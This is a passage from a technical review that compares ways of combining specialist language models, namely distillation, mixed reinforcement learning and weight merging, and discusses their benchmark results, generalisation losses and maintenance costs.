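- **A teacher for old skills.** A frozen copy of the merged starting point acts as an extra teacher on questions the checkpoint could already answer. Without it, recovery was 60.8%.

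The merged model is a poor final model but a good starting point for distillation, because merging brings the student's predictions closer to the teachers'. Liang and colleagues compared the 32 most likely next tokens of student and teacher, and found that merging raised the overlap by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, depending on the specialist. This fits the loss, under which the student learns fastest about tokens to which it already gives some probability.

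The recovery percentages make small differences look large. The checkpoint averaged 70.1 on the benchmarks and the specialists 73.7, so ten points of recovery amount to about a third of a benchmark point. Plain distillation and the full recipe differ by 2.4 benchmark points. The fine-tuning result is probably too low, because Liang and colleagues used the same learning rate as for distillation, which was one-fifth of the rate that worked best for fine-tuning in Xie and colleagues' tests on a different model. They also didn't train a model on the mixture by reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show whether specialists were needed at all.

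### Comparison with reinforcement learning on the mixture

Xie and colleagues did include that comparison. Mixed reinforcement learning recovered 92% to 104% of the specialists' gains in all eight combinations of model and task set, and it lost the least on other tests. It was weakest with the two smallest models, at 92% to 93% in three of their four runs. By contrast, Su and colleagues found interference in reward models, and Xiong and colleagues found it in vision-language models. When mixing does no harm, the main reason to train specialists is organisational. If one domain's rewards change, a team may have to retune the whole mixed run, but with specialists it can change only the one for that domain.

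*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared the arrangements on four kinds of puzzle: two logic games, string manipulation and an arithmetic game. Four 4-billion-parameter specialists taught an 8-billion-parameter student. Scores for the 8-billion-parameter models are averaged over five checkpoints taken during training.

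| Arrangement | Updates | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Four specialists, 4 billion parameters (the teachers) | Finished models | 44.7 |
| Four specialists, 8 billion parameters | 150 for each task | 41.8 |
| One model on the mixture, 8 billion parameters | 300 shared by four tasks | 47.7 |
| One model distilled from the teachers, 8 billion parameters | 300 shared by four tasks | 43.1 |

The mixed model beat the teachers, but it is twice their size, so the 8-billion-parameter specialists are a fairer test of mixing. With equal batch sizes, the mixed model trained on half as many examples of each task as the specialist did and used half as many updates as the specialists combined, yet it scored higher on all four tasks. The untrained model scored only 5.0, so much of the early progress may come from general habits, such as answering in the required form, which any of the four tasks can teach.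 Averaging scores over checkpoints also favours fast learning, so the specialists might have caught up by the end of a longer run.

The distilled student levelled off near its teachers' average. Its loss is lowest when its probabilities match the teacher's, so the loss gives it no incentive to solve a puzzle that the teacher would fail. Park and colleagues avoid this limit by training the student on the reward and using the teacher only to adjust the updates. For each token, they find the direction in which reinforcement learning had shifted the teacher's preferences, and make the part of the student's update along that direction up to 1.5 times as large. This raised the average to 58.8, and the student beat the matching teacher on every task. The method needs a reward and some successful attempts, since there is no update to enlarge when every attempt in a group gets the same score.

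### Weaker performance outside the trained tasks

A student can match its teachers on the trained tasks but lose ability on other tasks. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on three sets of mathematics problems, using specialists, mixed reinforcement learning and distillation. On harder competition problems, the distilled models scored an average of 11.2 points below the base model, and the models trained with mixed reinforcement learning scored 15.7 points below it.

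The base model's lead here comes partly from how Wang and colleagues grouped the tests. They counted a test as outside the training range if at least one of the three specialists scored 97% of the base model's score or less, so they selected tests on which training had already lowered a specialist's score. This affects the comparison between distillation and mixed training less, although they didn't tune either mixture extensively or repeat the training with different seeds.

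A stronger teacher alone didn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model teach the student on each of the three sets of mathematics problems separately, but the student still scored an average of 3.0 points below the base model on the harder tests. When they instead mixed 90% school mathematics with 10% problems from a broader collection, the student beat the base model on all five tests. Having the base model teach the student on some unrelated prompts also helped. In a run with a specialist teacher, adding coding prompts this way raised the score on the AIME 2025 competition from 60.8% to 67.5% and lowered the school mathematics score by only 0.2 points.

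Many agent tasks combine two skills, which makes them harder still. Wang and colleagues distilled coding and tool use from an external teacher, then tested the student on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent has to repair real software. The base model scored 6.6%, the mixed model 7.8%, the distilled student 8.1% and the teacher 9.8%. The student's lead over the mixed model is little more than one task in 500.

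In a second test, the student learned coding and long-document reading from separate teachers. It improved at both, but its score on questions about long code files stayed at 44, the same as the base model's. The mixed model scored 46 and the two teachers 50 and 58. All these scores are even, which suggests the test had 50 questions, so the mixed model's lead could be a single answer. The teachers were stronger general models that could already do the combined task, so some of the gap between them and the student may be due to the student's size.

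Mixed reinforcement learning can combine skills better than distillation when the model can learn the combination. Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer network on two arithmetic operations separately and tested it on applying one after the other. The distilled students quickly reached 80% to 90% and stopped improving, while the mixed model learned more slowly and overtook them. The mixed model gets a reward based on whether its answer is right, but the distilled student learns only from its teachers' probabilities, which may be wrong.

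### Keeping the student up to date

Upgrading one specialist is harder with a single distilled model than with a router. A better coding specialist improves the distilled model only after more distillation, which can disturb the other skills. On-policy distillation also requires running the other domains' environments again, because the student has to generate new trajectories in each. Fine-tuning on recorded trajectories is easier to repeat, since the unchanged specialists' trajectories can be reused and only the new specialist has to generate more.

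A short round of extra distillation may be enough to close a remaining gap with one specialist, but it can weaken the student elsewhere. After their main run, Liang and colleagues found that the student still trailed its general-reasoning specialist. They averaged the student's weights with that specialist's and distilled for 10 more updates, which took 35 GPU-hours compared with 550 for the main run. General reasoning rose from 96.9% to 99.6% of the specialist's score. The averaging also moved the student away from the domain-reasoning specialist. Domain reasoning fell from 100.2% of that specialist's score to 96.6% when the specialist did not teach again during these updates, and to 98.9% when it did.
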